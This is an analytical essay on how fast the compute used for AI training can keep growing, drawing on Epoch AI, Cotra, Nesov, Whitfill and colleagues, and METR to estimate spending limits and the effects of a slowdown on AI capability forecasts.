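In 2018 OpenAI reported that the compute used in the largest AI training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, growing more than elevenfold a year. OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero* acknowledged that cost would eventually limit this growth, but argued that the trend could continue for several more years. Hardware for the largest runs cost only a few million dollars, while the world spent about $1 trillion a year on computer hardware.

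That July, Carey (2018), in *Interpreting AI compute trends*, worked out when the money would run out:

years remaining = log₁₀(largest affordable cost / present cost) × years per tenfold rise in cost

Carey put the cost of AlphaGo Zero, a Go-playing system and the largest project at the time, at about $10 million. Compute use was growing about tenfold a year while its price fell much more slowly, so the cost of the largest project would rise tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years. A technology company might spend up to $20 billion, about the yearly research budget of Amazon or Google, and costs would reach that limit in roughly four years. The US government might spend $200 billion, or 1% of the country's output, the same share it once spent on the Manhattan Project. That would extend the trend by another year or so. Even if new hardware made computing a thousand times cheaper, the trend could last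 at most ten years. A small error in Carey's conversion of the growth rates makes these times about 8% too long but doesn't change the conclusion.

In *AI and Compute*, Lohn and Musser (2022) repeated the exercise using cloud computing prices. On OpenAI's trend, a training run would cost over $450 million at the end of 2021. By May 2023 it would cost as much as the search for the Higgs boson ($13 billion), and by June 2026 more than US GDP. If the price of computing halved every two years, the cost would pass US GDP only 11 months later.

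The trend broke long before it reached any of these limits. *“AI and Compute” trend isn't predictive of what is happening* reports that the compute used in the largest training run doubled less than once between 2018 and 2021, after doubling about ten times in the previous three years. The language model GPT-3, released in 2020, probably cost $5 million to $12 million to train, about a two-thousandth of what Carey thought a company could afford. Lohn and Musser noticed that GPT-3 had used less than a fifth of the compute the trend predicted, and suggested that the slowdown might already have begun.

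Budget arithmetic therefore gave a correct latest date for the end of the trend, but didn't show that it would end much earlier. It also didn't help predict what came next. Lohn and Musser expected AI progress to rely more on better algorithms, partly because the traffic between processors was making larger training runs hard to manage. One of the largest models at the time had used 4,480 GPUs. But by March 2025 the leading AI supercomputer, xAI's Colossus, had 200,000 chips, according to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025). Training compute has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, much more slowly than in OpenAI's trend but far faster than chips improve.

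Lohn and Musser estimated that 35 million AI processors reached data centers each year, 28 million of them from Nvidia, and calculated that by the end of 2025 a single training run would need all of them for three years. They knew their count was too high, and Epoch AI's sales records show that Nvidia sold fewer than 800,000 AI chips in 2022. But when demand doubles every 3.4 months, even an error that large moves the predicted date by only about 18 months.

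The assumed growth rate matters far more. Epoch AI's *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems* estimated that training costs were growing about threefold a year. At that rate, the most expensive training run would cost more than 1% of US output in 2032, with a 90% confidence interval of 2031 to 2036. On the trend that Lohn and Musser extended, it would have passed 1% in 2024.

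### The present growth rate

Epoch AI lowered its estimate of current growth during 2026. In January, it reported that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter had grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022 (90% confidence interval, 2.7 to 4.1), or doubled every seven months. In October, it estimated growth of about sixfold in 2023 and 2.5-fold a year since 2024, the latter a doubling every nine months.

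The two estimates differ mainly because they cover different years. In January, Epoch AI fitted a single exponential to all its data from 2022 onwards, so the surge in buying after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4 made the whole line steeper. Nvidia's quarterly sales of H100 and H200 chips rose from about 57,000 at the start of 2023 to 422,000 at the end. The October estimate separates that surge from the years after it, so the revision does not mean that growth fell from 3.3-fold to 2.5-fold between January and October.

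Growth may have slowed further since 2024, but the evidence is not statistically significant. Some buyers may also have been waiting for Nvidia's Rubin chips, which had not contributed to the company's reported sales by the end of July.

If price-performance rises 1.4-fold a year, spending must rise about 1.8-fold a year (2.5 / 1.4) for the computing power bought to grow 2.5-fold a year. The table gives the result for slower spending growth.

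| Yearly change in spending | Yearly growth in computing power bought | Doubling time | Growth over five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up 79% | 2.5-fold | 9 months | 98-fold |
| Up 50% | 2.1-fold | 11 months | 41-fold |
| Up 25% | 1.75-fold | 15 months | 16-fold |
| None | 1.4-fold | 2.1 years | 5-fold |
| Down 20% | 1.12-fold | 6.1 years | 1.8-fold |

If price-performance kept improving by 49% a year, as it has since 2023, the doubling time with flat spending would be 1.7 years.

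Growth in the total stock of AI chips would slow more gradually than growth in yearly purchases. After several years of 2.5-fold annual growth, the stock equals about 1.7 times the latest year's purchases. In the first year of flat spending, the stock would still grow by about 84%, because that year's purchases would be large compared with everything bought before. It would grow by 64% in the second year, and its growth rate would fall toward 40% over several more years. A forecaster who watched only the total stock would be late to notice that spending had stopped growing.

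### Is growth to 2030 feasible?

*AI in 2030*, a 2025 Epoch AI report commissioned by Google DeepMind, concludes that current trends can probably continue until 2030. Epoch AI expects the compute used for the largest training runs to keep growing four- to fivefold a year, so training the largest models of 2030 would take about 1,000 times as much compute as in 2025. The hardware for such a run would cost around $200 billion. Epoch AI considered whether developers might run out of money, data, chips or electricity and found nothing that would clearly stop growth before 2030, though its main doubt is whether investors will keep paying.

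It also expected the world's total AI compute to grow only 2.3-fold a year, about half as fast as training compute. Training runs can outgrow the total for a while, because in 2025 a single large run occupied only about 2.5% of it. With training compute growing 4.5-fold a year, that share would be

2.5% × (4.5 / 2.3)ᵗ

after t years, which reaches 100% in 5.5 years. By about 2031, one training run would need every AI chip in the world. The growth of training compute must therefore slow by then at the latest, even if nothing interrupts the supply of chips. It would probably slow earlier, since developers also need chips to serve customers and run experiments.

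AI companies can also grow faster than the industry by taking a larger share of the industry's chips. OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold in both 2024 and 2025, according to Epoch AI, while newly installed compute worldwide grew 2.7-fold in 2025. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that Anthropic's spending on compute has risen fourfold a year, from $433 million in 2023 to nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. Two more years at that pace would bring it to about $640 billion a year. That is close to what the largest cloud companies together are investing in 2026, so Anthropic's growth will almost certainly slow before then.

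The first year of results supports *AI in 2030*. Total compute has grown slightly faster than the report projected. It also projected that the largest AI developers would earn hundreds of billions of dollars a year by 2030, and in July 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic were already earning at a combined annual rate of $100 billion. But this is only one year out of five, and the first years are the cheapest. The report argued that companies had already committed to the next generation of data centers, so investors' patience would be tested later.

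### Longer waits for larger projects

Yafah Edelman and Anson Ho of Epoch AI argued in 2025 that the growth of AI computing would slow soon, even without a financial crisis or a shortage of chips, because larger projects have longer lead times. Lead time is the time between deciding to build computing capacity and using it.

| What a developer has to do | Size of investment | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
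| Rent GPUs | Under $30 million | Almost none |
| Buy GPUs | $30 million to $1 billion | About 6 months |
| Build a data center | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| Build a very large data center and its power plant | $10 billion to $30 billion | 2–3 years |
| Upgrade a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Build an advanced chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

Edelman and Ho conclude from these estimates that each tenfold increase in compute adds about a year of lead time. They expect investors to proceed in stages, waiting for each to produce revenue before paying for the next, because nobody knows how much a thousand times more compute would earn, and overestimating it would be extremely expensive. Longer lead times would therefore slow growth, though they would matter little if investors paid for a thousandfold increase all at once.

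One estimate found that OpenAI had more than $15 billion worth of compute, growing 2.2-fold a year. If that trend continues, the stock reaches a trillion dollars around 2030. Lengthening lead times would delay this to around 2035. A rough calculation gives much the same result. On a log scale, a 2.2-fold increase is about a third of a tenfold increase. If each tenfold increase adds a year to lead times, each 2.2-fold increase takes about a third of a year longer than the last. The first five take 1, 1.3, 1.7, 2.0 and 2.4 years, and part of a sixth brings the total to a little over nine years.

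The slowdown has not appeared so far. Epoch AI finds that the record for computing power in a single data center has doubled every seven months since August 2024. The largest site had the equivalent of 100,000 H100 chips in September 2024 and 300,000 by June 2025. Some companies build much faster than the table suggests. xAI completed the first phase of Colossus in 122 days. Investors have also been less cautious than Edelman and Ho assumed, paying for new sites before it was clear how much the previous ones could earn.

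But the most important part of the prediction remains untested. Data centers that opened in 2026 mostly reflect decisions from 2024 and 2025, and no AI developer has yet reached the scale at which Edelman and Ho think it would need new chip factories. Meta's Hyperion, a data center of more than 1.5 gigawatts, was expected to take four to five years. If lead times lengthen as Edelman and Ho predict, the effect should appear around the end of the decade.

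### A slowdown after 2028

In *Slowdown After 2028*, Nesov (2025) expects money to run short first. He compares the largest training systems of 2022, 2024 and 2026. GPT-4 trained on about 24,000 chips in 2022, the leading models of 2024 used about 100,000 newer chips, and OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, was due to have 400,000 to 500,000 still newer ones in 2026. Across these systems, computing power rises about 160-fold in four years, or 3.55-fold a year.

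The cost of such a system rises about 2.35-fold a year, from $4 billion to $5 billion in 2024 to $22 billion to $28 billion in 2026. At that rate it would reach $140 billion in 2028, which Nesov considers barely plausible, and $770 billion in 2030, which he thinks nobody would pay unless AI had become far more capable and profitable. If budgets stop growing after 2028, computing power will grow only as fast as price-performance, at 1.4-fold a year. The largest systems would have become about 2,000 times more powerful between 2022 and 2028, and repeating that increase would take

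ln 2,000 / ln 1.4 = 22.6 years

or until about 2050.

Readers of the essay raised two objections. The first was that if demand stopped growing, Nvidia would probably have to cut its prices and accept lower profit margins, which could make data centers 30 to 60% cheaper. Nesov replied that even a 60% cut would save less than three of the 22 years, because it can happen only once.

Another reader preferred to start from the supply of chips, where growth comes from more computing power per square millimeter of silicon, more silicon, and a larger share of it for each training system. After a slowdown, computing power per square millimeter might still grow by 20% a year and silicon production by 30%, which multiply to 1.56-fold growth a year. The 2,000-fold increase would then take about 17 years. This assumes that chip factories keep expanding production by 30% a year while their customers' budgets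 stay flat, so silicon would have to become steadily cheaper. It seems more likely to become more expensive, since each new manufacturing process costs more per square millimeter.

Events through 2026 fit Nesov's growth figures well, but it is too early to test the slowdown. A doubling time of seven months for the largest data center equals 3.3-fold growth a year, close to his 3.55. His $140 billion system for 2028 looks more affordable than it did when he wrote, because it would cost about an eighth of what analysts now expect the largest cloud companies to invest that year. The $770 billion system would cost nearly two thirds of the investment they expect in 2030.

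### What companies plan to spend

Most of the money comes from a few very large cloud companies, known as hyperscalers, and forecasts of their capital expenditure rose repeatedly during 2026. In May, TrendForce's *North American AI Data Center Expansion Drives 2026 CapEx* (2026) put the 2026 total for nine American and Chinese companies at about $830 billion. That was 79% more than in 2025, up from the 61% growth the market research firm had previously forecast. Its estimate for 2027, which DRAMeXchange published, was about $1.3 trillion. TrendForce has since raised its forecasts to $957 billion for 2026 and more than $1.5 trillion for 2027.

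Wall Street analysts also raised their average forecast for 2026 AI capital expenditure from roughly $485 billion in January to $730 billion in July, according to The Next Web (2026).

However, analysts expect almost no growth in capital expenditure after 2027. The table uses the consensus in Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)*. The last column assumes that purchases of computing power rise in line with capital expenditure and that price-performance improves 1.4-fold a year.

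| Year | Capital expenditure | Change from previous year | Implied growth in computing power bought |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $241 billion | Up 56% | |
| 2025 | $416 billion | Up 73% | 2.4-fold |
| 2026 | $777 billion | Up 87% | 2.6-fold |
| 2027 | $1.1 trillion | Up 42% | 2.0-fold |
| 2028 | $1.2 trillion | Up 9% | 1.5-fold |
| 2029 | $1.1 trillion | Down 8% | 1.3-fold |
| 2030 | $1.2 trillion | Up 9% | 1.5-fold |

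If the consensus is right, the nine-month doubling ends in 2027. Yearly purchases would grow about threefold between 2027 and 2030, compared with 16-fold at the present rate. This is close to Nesov's scenario, except that the slowdown comes a year earlier.

Analysts' forecasts of flat spending in 2029 and 2030 deserve little confidence, because they raised their forecast for 2026 by half within six months. Companies seldom announce budgets more than a year or two ahead, so the flat forecasts may reflect a lack of information more than an expected halt in growth. But the next revisions may not be upward, and analysts who extend recent budgets would also be late to notice a fall.

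Some of the extra spending buys no extra computing power. IEEE ComSoc's *Dell'Oro* (2026) reports that higher memory prices raised the price of nearly all servers in the first quarter of 2026. A memory shortage like this raises spending and lowers price-performance, but may hardly change the amount of AI compute.

### Can the companies pay for it?

Until recently, the hyperscalers paid for data centers out of the cash their businesses generated. In June 2026 Epoch AI compared this operating cash flow with capital expenditure at Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle. Since early 2023, capital expenditure had grown about 70% a year and operating cash flow about 23%. If those trends continued, the companies' combined capital expenditure would overtake their combined operating cash flow around the third quarter of 2026.

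The date when capital expenditure overtakes operating cash flow differs widely between companies. Oracle had already reached that point and Amazon was reaching it. On the same trends, Alphabet would follow in early 2027, Meta in the third quarter of 2027 and Microsoft in the third quarter of 2028. The Next Web reported that Amazon's operating cash flow rose 30% to $148.5 billion in the year to March 2026, but the cash left after capital expenditure fell from about $26 billion to $1.2 billion.

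These companies can cross the line and remain profitable, because accountants spread the cost of a server over the years it is in use. Profits therefore fall later and more gradually than cash. The companies can also use savings, borrow or sell shares. FactSet (2026) describes a shift towards debt, new shares and large leases, and The Decoder reports that Alphabet raised $85 billion by selling shares.

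Outside money can extend the growth, but the amounts needed rise quickly. If capital expenditure and operating cash flow were both $700 billion and kept growing at 70% and 23% a year respectively, the annual gap between them would be about $330 billion after one year, $960 billion after two and $2.1 trillion after three. Lenders and shareholders might well cover the first gap, but the third is larger than the total capital expenditure analysts expect from the hyperscalers in 2030. So if growth continues at 70% until 2029, most of the money will have to come from much higher revenue.

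### What the spending implies about expected returns

A simple calculation gives a rough idea of how much revenue investors must be expecting. If equipment lasts five years and investors want a return of 10% a year, every $100 they spend has to bring in

100 × 0.10 / (1 − 1.10⁻⁵) = $26 a year

after electricity and other running costs. The $777 billion that analysts expect for 2026 would have to earn about $205 billion a year for five years. Five years of spending at $1.15 trillion, the average in the forecasts for 2027 to 2030, would require about $1.5 trillion a year.

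That is 15 times the rate at which OpenAI and Anthropic were earning in July 2026. The comparison exaggerates the gap somewhat, because buildings last longer than five years and hyperscalers also use the hardware for search, for advertising and to serve other customers. *AI in 2030* argues that returns on this scale are possible. It estimates that doubling workers' output on half the tasks that people can do remotely would raise economic output by 7 to 10%, or $2 trillion to $3 trillion a year in the United States alone. But it doubts that companies could reorganize so much work by 2030, even if the technology were ready.

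Investors don't need to be confident of such an outcome. A 50% chance of earning $3 trillion a year has the same expected value as a guaranteed $1.5 trillion a year. Investors may therefore spend heavily despite a substantial chance of losing most of the money, so their spending is only weak evidence that the revenue will arrive. A company may also invest mainly because it fears losing customers to a rival that does.

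Earlier market expectations turned out to be reasonable. *AI in 2030* cites an estimate that Nvidia's share price made sense only if its yearly revenue rose to about $200 billion. By the last quarter of 2025, buyers were spending about $190 billion a year on Nvidia's AI chips, according to Epoch AI's sales data. But growth in the 2030s depends on data center owners earning back what they spend on chips, and the sales data don't show that they will.

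### Power, memory and packaging

Chip production and electricity supply would limit the growth of AI computing even if companies had unlimited money. If each year AI compute grows 2.5-fold and chips become 1.4 times as energy-efficient, electricity use has to grow about 1.8-fold a year.

*AI in 2030* projected slower growth in power use, reaching about 1.2% of the world's electricity in 2030. That now looks too low. In July 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* put AI's power use at tens of gigawatts, comparable to New York State's. If that means 30 gigawatts running continuously, AI already uses about 1% of the world's electricity. Four more years of 1.8-fold annual growth would take it to around 300 gigawatts, or about a tenth of the world's electricity. That would require far more construction than *AI in 2030* examined, so its conclusion that power won't stop growth before 2030 may not apply.

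Individual sites face a similar problem. Colossus needed 300 megawatts in March 2025, and Pilz and colleagues found that the power needs of leading AI supercomputers had doubled every year. At that rate, the largest would need almost 10 gigawatts by 2030, more than nearly any power plant produces. Developers can avoid part of this problem by dividing a training run among several sites, as Google has done, or by building their own gas plants or solar panels with batteries. These options cost more and take time, but they make a sudden stop in growth unlikely.

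The supply of high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging, rather than of processors, limited the production of AI chips in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. High-bandwidth memory consists of stacked memory chips placed right beside the processor, and advanced packaging connects the two. A reader who replied to Nesov estimated that AI used only 5 to 10% of TSMC's most advanced production in 2025, so AI companies could get more processors by displacing other customers as soon as packaging and memory allowed.

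This suggests that supply can grow quickly for a while and then much more slowly. Packaging and memory lines are easier to expand than the most advanced chip factories, and production has been increasing fast. Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom's shipments of the AI chips it makes for Google rose by about 65% between the second and third quarters of 2026, to roughly 800,000, and that the total computing power shipped doubled. But once AI takes up most of the advanced production, further growth will depend on new factories, which have lead times of four to five years. That would slow growth even if investors were still eager to spend.

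### When would spending outgrow the world economy?

The firmest limit on spending is the size of the world economy. Carey's method gives the latest dates, with one change to allow for economic growth:

years remaining = ln(s × Y / C) / ln(growth factor of spending / growth factor of output)

Here s is the largest share of world output that could go to data centers, Y is world output, and C is present spending. Dell'Oro, a market research firm, expects worldwide data center capital spending to exceed $1 trillion in 2026, IEEE ComSoc reports. That would be more than 0.8% of world output, which is about $120 trillion. The table assumes that output grows 5% a year in current dollars.

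| Share of world output | Year reached if spending grows 70% a year | Year reached if spending grows 40% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2028 | 2029 |
| 5% | 2030 | 2032 |
| 10% | 2031 | 2035 |
| 25% | 2033 | 2038 |

About a quarter of world output goes to investment of every kind, including houses, roads and factories. If data center spending kept growing 70% a year, it would take up all of that investment by 2033. Long before then, data centers would be competing with everything else for builders, electrical equipment and savings. Even 5% of world output would be extraordinary for one industry, so 70% growth is unlikely to last beyond about 2030. As in the earlier forecasts, the choice of limit makes little difference, because doubling the share that data centers could take would extend the growth by only about 17 months.

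Economic models of AI sometimes imply a much higher limit. In one that Epoch AI helped to develop, the best policy is to invest $25 trillion in AI immediately, because AI that could do all human work would be worth even more. Edelman and Ho call this result dubious, since real investors don't know whether or when such AI will arrive. Sam Altman of OpenAI met with disbelief when he tried to raise $7 trillion for chips and data centers in early 2024.

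AI could extend the growth further if it made the economy grow much faster, but this would have to happen very soon to change these dates much. If world output grew 10% a year instead of 5%, spending that rose 70% a year would take only about five months longer to reach 5% of output.

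## What happens to AI forecasts if computing growth slows?

If AI spending levels off after 2027, as Wall Street analysts expect, forecasts that extend recent AI progress into the 2030s will probably be too early. The size of the error depends on what limits AI research. If developers need ever more compute to find better algorithms, slower compute growth will slow algorithmic progress too. But if AI systems can do much of the research themselves, progress could continue on the hardware developers already own.

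### Cotra's biological anchors

The best-known forecast built on a computing trend is Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report on "biological anchors", written for Open Philanthropy. Cotra wanted to know when someone would train transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She estimated how much compute this would take from several comparisons with biology, such as the amount of calculation a human brain does while growing up. She then worked out when a developer could afford it:

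affordable training compute = largest training budget × computation per dollar

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 forecast assumed, in its central case, that computation per dollar would double every two and a half years and level off late in the century, after improving about a millionfold. Spending on the largest training run would reach $1 billion in 2025, then double every two years until it hit 1% of US output. Better algorithms would also reduce the compute required, up to a limit. Her median date for transformative AI was around 2050.

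After 2025, Cotra assumes that computation per dollar grows 1.32-fold a year and spending 1.41-fold. Together these give 1.87-fold yearly growth in training compute, far below the fivefold yearly growth since 2020. Her hardware assumption was close, since computation per dollar has grown about 1.4-fold a year. Her spending assumption was also reasonable at first. GPT-3 cost $5 million to $12 million in 2020, so reaching her figure of $1 billion in 2025 takes growth of 2.4- to 2.9-fold a year, not far below the actual 3.5-fold. But she assumed that spending growth would then slow to 1.41-fold a year, which has not happened yet. On her path, the largest budget would reach 1% of US output in the early 2040s, compared with 2032 in Epoch AI's later estimate.

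Her hardware ceiling now looks too high, at least for conventional chips. By Ho and colleagues' estimates, computing could become at most about 2,300 times cheaper than on an H100, which implies a total gain since 2020 of well under 100,000-fold. A ceiling that low would not have changed her forecast much before the middle of the century. The early slowdown in spending growth mattered far more, because it delayed by a decade or more the date when developers could afford the larger amounts of compute on her list.

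### From compute to task length

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) starts from an ability that researchers already measure, whereas Cotra had to guess how much compute a distant goal would need. That ability is the task time horizon, the length of task that AI completes at a given success rate. METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, found that the 50% horizon for software tasks doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. Compute grew exponentially over the same years, and Whitfill and colleagues asked what would happen to the horizon trend if compute growth slowed.

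Their model has two equations. In the first, the horizon Y depends on training compute C multiplied by A, which measures how much the algorithms get out of each unit of compute:

Y = F(A × C)

If algorithms become twice as efficient, the effect is the same as doubling the compute. The second equation describes how algorithms improve:

yearly change in A ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

Here E is experimental compute, the computing power developers use to try out ideas. The exponent λ measures how much extra experiments help, and β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. This is the same kind of equation Bloom and colleagues used for chips, with experimental compute in place of researchers.

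Dividing by A gives a growth rate proportional to E^λ / A^β. That rate can stay constant only if the top and bottom of the fraction grow equally fast, which requires

growth rate of A = (λ/β) × growth rate of E

Whitfill and colleagues calculate that while compute grows as quickly as it does now, algorithms settle into this pattern within months. They also assume that training and experiments each keep a fixed share of a developer's compute, so C and E grow at the same rate. Putting the pieces together gives

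growth rate of Y = γ × (1 + λ/β) × growth rate of compute

where γ is the percentage by which the horizon lengthens when training compute rises by 1% and the algorithms stay the same. The horizon and compute both grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025, so γ must have been roughly constant. If it stays constant, halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of the horizon. On a log scale, a fall from fourfold to twofold growth a year counts as a halving.

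In this model, slower compute growth makes training runs grow more slowly and also slows algorithmic progress, because researchers can run fewer experiments. A forecaster who lowered only the growth of training runs and left algorithmic progress on its old trend would underestimate the delay.

### A test on two model families

To check that γ is constant, Whitfill and colleagues needed models that differed in compute but not in algorithms, so they used Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, each of which comes in several sizes trained in much the same way. On log scales, the horizon rose roughly in a straight line with training compute over about four orders of magnitude. A single slope for both families explained 91% of the variation within each family and benchmark, and 95% after they adjusted for how efficiently each model had used its compute. The slope was about 0.45, so ten times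 as much compute made the horizon 2.8 times as long.

The forum post *10x more training compute = 5x greater task length (kind of)* compared models from different years and found a steeper relationship. The theory predicts this, since newer models had better algorithms as well as more compute.

The test is fairly weak. It covers only two model families, and the line flattens somewhat for the largest models. Whitfill and colleagues inferred most of the horizons from scores on other benchmarks, and they measured the Llama horizons less carefully than METR usually does. More importantly, the test concerns only the first equation. Models within a family share their algorithms, so comparing them provides no evidence that experimental compute drives algorithmic progress.

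If the flattening is real, it would make a slowdown worse. When Whitfill and colleagues let γ fall as compute rises, the fit improved to 97%, and the projected delay in reaching one-week tasks grew from two years to seven.

### How late would longer tasks arrive?

Whitfill and colleagues used OpenAI's 2025 projection of its spending on compute, in which growth slows from about 2028, and assumed that the cost of computing would keep falling at its 2018–2025 rate. Under these assumptions, AI would reach 50% success on one-month tasks in 2033, instead of 2029 if the past trend continued. It would reach 80% success seven years later than the past trend implies.

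The 80% forecast slips further because the 80% horizon is always shorter than the 50% horizon, so it has more doublings left to reach one month when the slowdown begins. If each doubling takes seven months before the slowdown and 14 months afterwards, a milestone one doubling after the slowdown begins arrives seven months late, and a milestone six doublings after it begins arrives three and a half years late. Near-term forecasts can therefore be accurate even if the computing trend is about to slow, while nearly all of the delay affects forecasts of the most advanced abilities.

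In OpenAI's records, compute and the horizon grew at almost the same rate, so under this model their doubling times are about equal. The table applies that rule to several growth rates. The last column shows how long the horizon would take to grow from one-day tasks (8 working hours) to one-month tasks (about 167 hours).

| Growth in a developer's compute | Doubling time of the horizon | From one-day to one-month tasks |
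|---|---|---|
| 3.3-fold a year (the old trend) | 7 months | 2.6 years |
| 2.5-fold (chip purchases since 2024) | 9 months | 3.3 years |
| 1.75-fold (spending up 25% a year) | 15 months | 5.4 years |
| 1.4-fold (flat spending) | 25 months | 9 years |

The second row matters even if the industry keeps expanding. Once the top developers hold most of the world's AI compute, their growth will depend on total production. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* notes that this could slow their models' progress.

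### Has the horizon trend sped up?

Since 2024 the horizon has grown much faster than the trend that Whitfill and colleagues extended. In January 2026 METR (2026) put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days, or 17-fold growth a year, compared with about 3.3-fold on the seven-month trend. With METR's previous set of tasks, the doubling time was 109 days, or tenfold growth a year. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found a smaller acceleration of 40% in October 2024, which would shorten a seven-month doubling time to five months.

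These rates lead to very different forecasts even over a short period. The 80% horizon passed three hours in April 2026, which leaves 5.8 doublings to reach one-month tasks. That would happen in late 2029 at seven months per doubling, or in late 2027 at 89 days per doubling. Newer measurements have not narrowed the range much, because the best models are becoming too capable for the tests to measure well. Kinniment and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report for METR that the abilities that matter for AI research are also getting harder to measure.

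The acceleration in the horizon's growth is a problem for the model because training compute did not speed up to match. The claim that γ is constant depends on both growing steadily. One explanation is the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that reasoning models improve roughly two to three times as fast as other models on three of its four measures, but found no acceleration on the fourth.

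Developers train reasoning models partly by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts. Reinforcement learning used very little compute at first, so developers could increase it much faster than their total compute. The forum post *METR Time Horizons* therefore predicts that progress will slow once reinforcement learning uses a sizable share of training compute, possibly returning to seven-month doublings by the end of 2026. If that is right, the recent pace is a temporary departure from the old relationship.

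Alternatively, each increase in compute may now lengthen the horizon by more than it used to. If OpenAI's recent fourfold yearly growth in computing power produces a doubling every 89 days, flat spending would produce a doubling about once a year. Progress from one-day to one-month tasks would then take a little over four years instead of nine. Proportionality would still hold, and a slowdown in compute would still cut the growth rate by three quarters, but the milestones would arrive much sooner than Whitfill and colleagues forecast.

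### Can AI labor replace missing hardware?

The second equation leaves out researchers. Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge that they did this partly for simplicity, and that it rules out a "software-only singularity", in which AI systems improve algorithms, the better algorithms produce better AI researchers, and progress accelerates without new hardware. People who expect this feedback loop can therefore reject the model's forecast even if they accept every other step.

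In an appendix, Whitfill and colleagues add labor to the equation. They give labor two thirds of the weight in algorithmic research and compute one third, based on an estimate for OpenAI, and assume the staff keeps growing 1.6-fold a year. Halving the growth of compute then cuts the horizon's growth by about 45% instead of 50%. The difference is small because training runs still depend directly on compute and a human workforce grows slowly.

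By the appendix's formula, if compute growth fell from 3.3-fold to 1.8-fold a year, research labor would have to grow about 5.5-fold a year to keep the horizon on its old trend. No company could hire people that quickly, but AI could make research labor grow much faster by multiplying the work each person does.

Ryan Greenblatt proposed a simple way to estimate the effect in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*:

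speed of algorithmic progress = labor^0.55 × compute^0.45

Labor here means how fast researchers work, so at a value of 4 they do four hours of work in every hour. If labor rises to 4 and compute stays at 1, algorithms improve 2.15 times as fast. Greenblatt attributes about two thirds of AI progress to algorithms and one third to larger training runs, so overall progress is 2/3 × 2.15 + 1/3, or about 1.75 times as fast. Doubling the overall pace would take a labor value of about 5.3. He also considers labor exponents of 0.3 or 0.7 somewhat plausible, and with those, a labor value of 4 would make overall progress 1.3 or 2.1 times as fast, respectively.

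The formula assumes that labor can always partly substitute for compute. This substitution has a limit, because a researcher who has used up the computing budget has to wait, however fast they think. Greenblatt trusts the formula only for changes of less than about 30-fold. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* also suggests that much of the measured progress in algorithms may come from a few changes that help more in larger training runs. Extra researchers could not reproduce those gains if training runs stopped growing.

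How much AI speeds up researchers is also uncertain. In April 2026, Greenblatt's best guess for the speedup at Anthropic was only about 1.55 times. In July, Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, started from Anthropic's report that its contributors were merging eight times as much code a day as in 2021–2024. If coding took half of their time before AI and the rest of their work did not speed up, their output would grow by a factor of 8^0.5, or about 2.8. Kwa lowered this to about 2.5 because AI may write longer code than people and researchers now produce a lot of code that is barely useful.

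Kwa's calculation also shows how much hardware still contributes. With compute tripling every year, Greenblatt's exponent of 0.45 means that hardware alone multiplies research input by 3^0.45, or about 1.6, each year. If compute grew only 1.4-fold a year, hardware would multiply research input by only 1.16.

### Evidence from inside Anthropic

The newest evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal records on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use, and interviewed about 15 employees. METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025.

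The estimate comes from an index that combines many benchmark scores. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analyzing the data gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. To explain that lower figure, METR suggested that the index may have underrated Anthropic's earlier models, which would exaggerate the speedup, or that Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

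METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It tentatively guesses that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of the acceleration, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026). Outsiders cannot check this reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

In METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025), experts gave a median 20% chance that AI progress would speed up threefold by 2029, and superforecasters gave 8%.

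Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that labor can drive progress. If overall progress is now twice as fast while training compute has grown at its old pace, algorithms must be improving two to three times as fast as before. If labor and experimental compute matter equally, labor must speed up by the square of that, or four to nine times. Because ideas also get harder to find, she estimates that labor now needs a speedup of about tenfold. Anthropic's staff informally report a speedup of about twelvefold. She argues that better AI will speed up researchers further, and that a naive extrapolation of this loop leads to superintelligence within a year.

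Squaring is correct only if experimental compute also kept growing at its old pace, which Tadepalli (2026) disputes in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*. He points out that a company whose researchers suddenly have more ideas to test has a strong reason to buy them more computing power. METR ruled out a surge in training compute as the cause, but that leaves open a surge in compute for experiments. After accounting for experimental compute, Tadepalli puts AI's share of the acceleration below 50%. Greenblatt's formula makes this plausible. If labor and experimental compute rose by the same factor, labor would get 55% of the credit, and 55% of METR's 80% is 44%.

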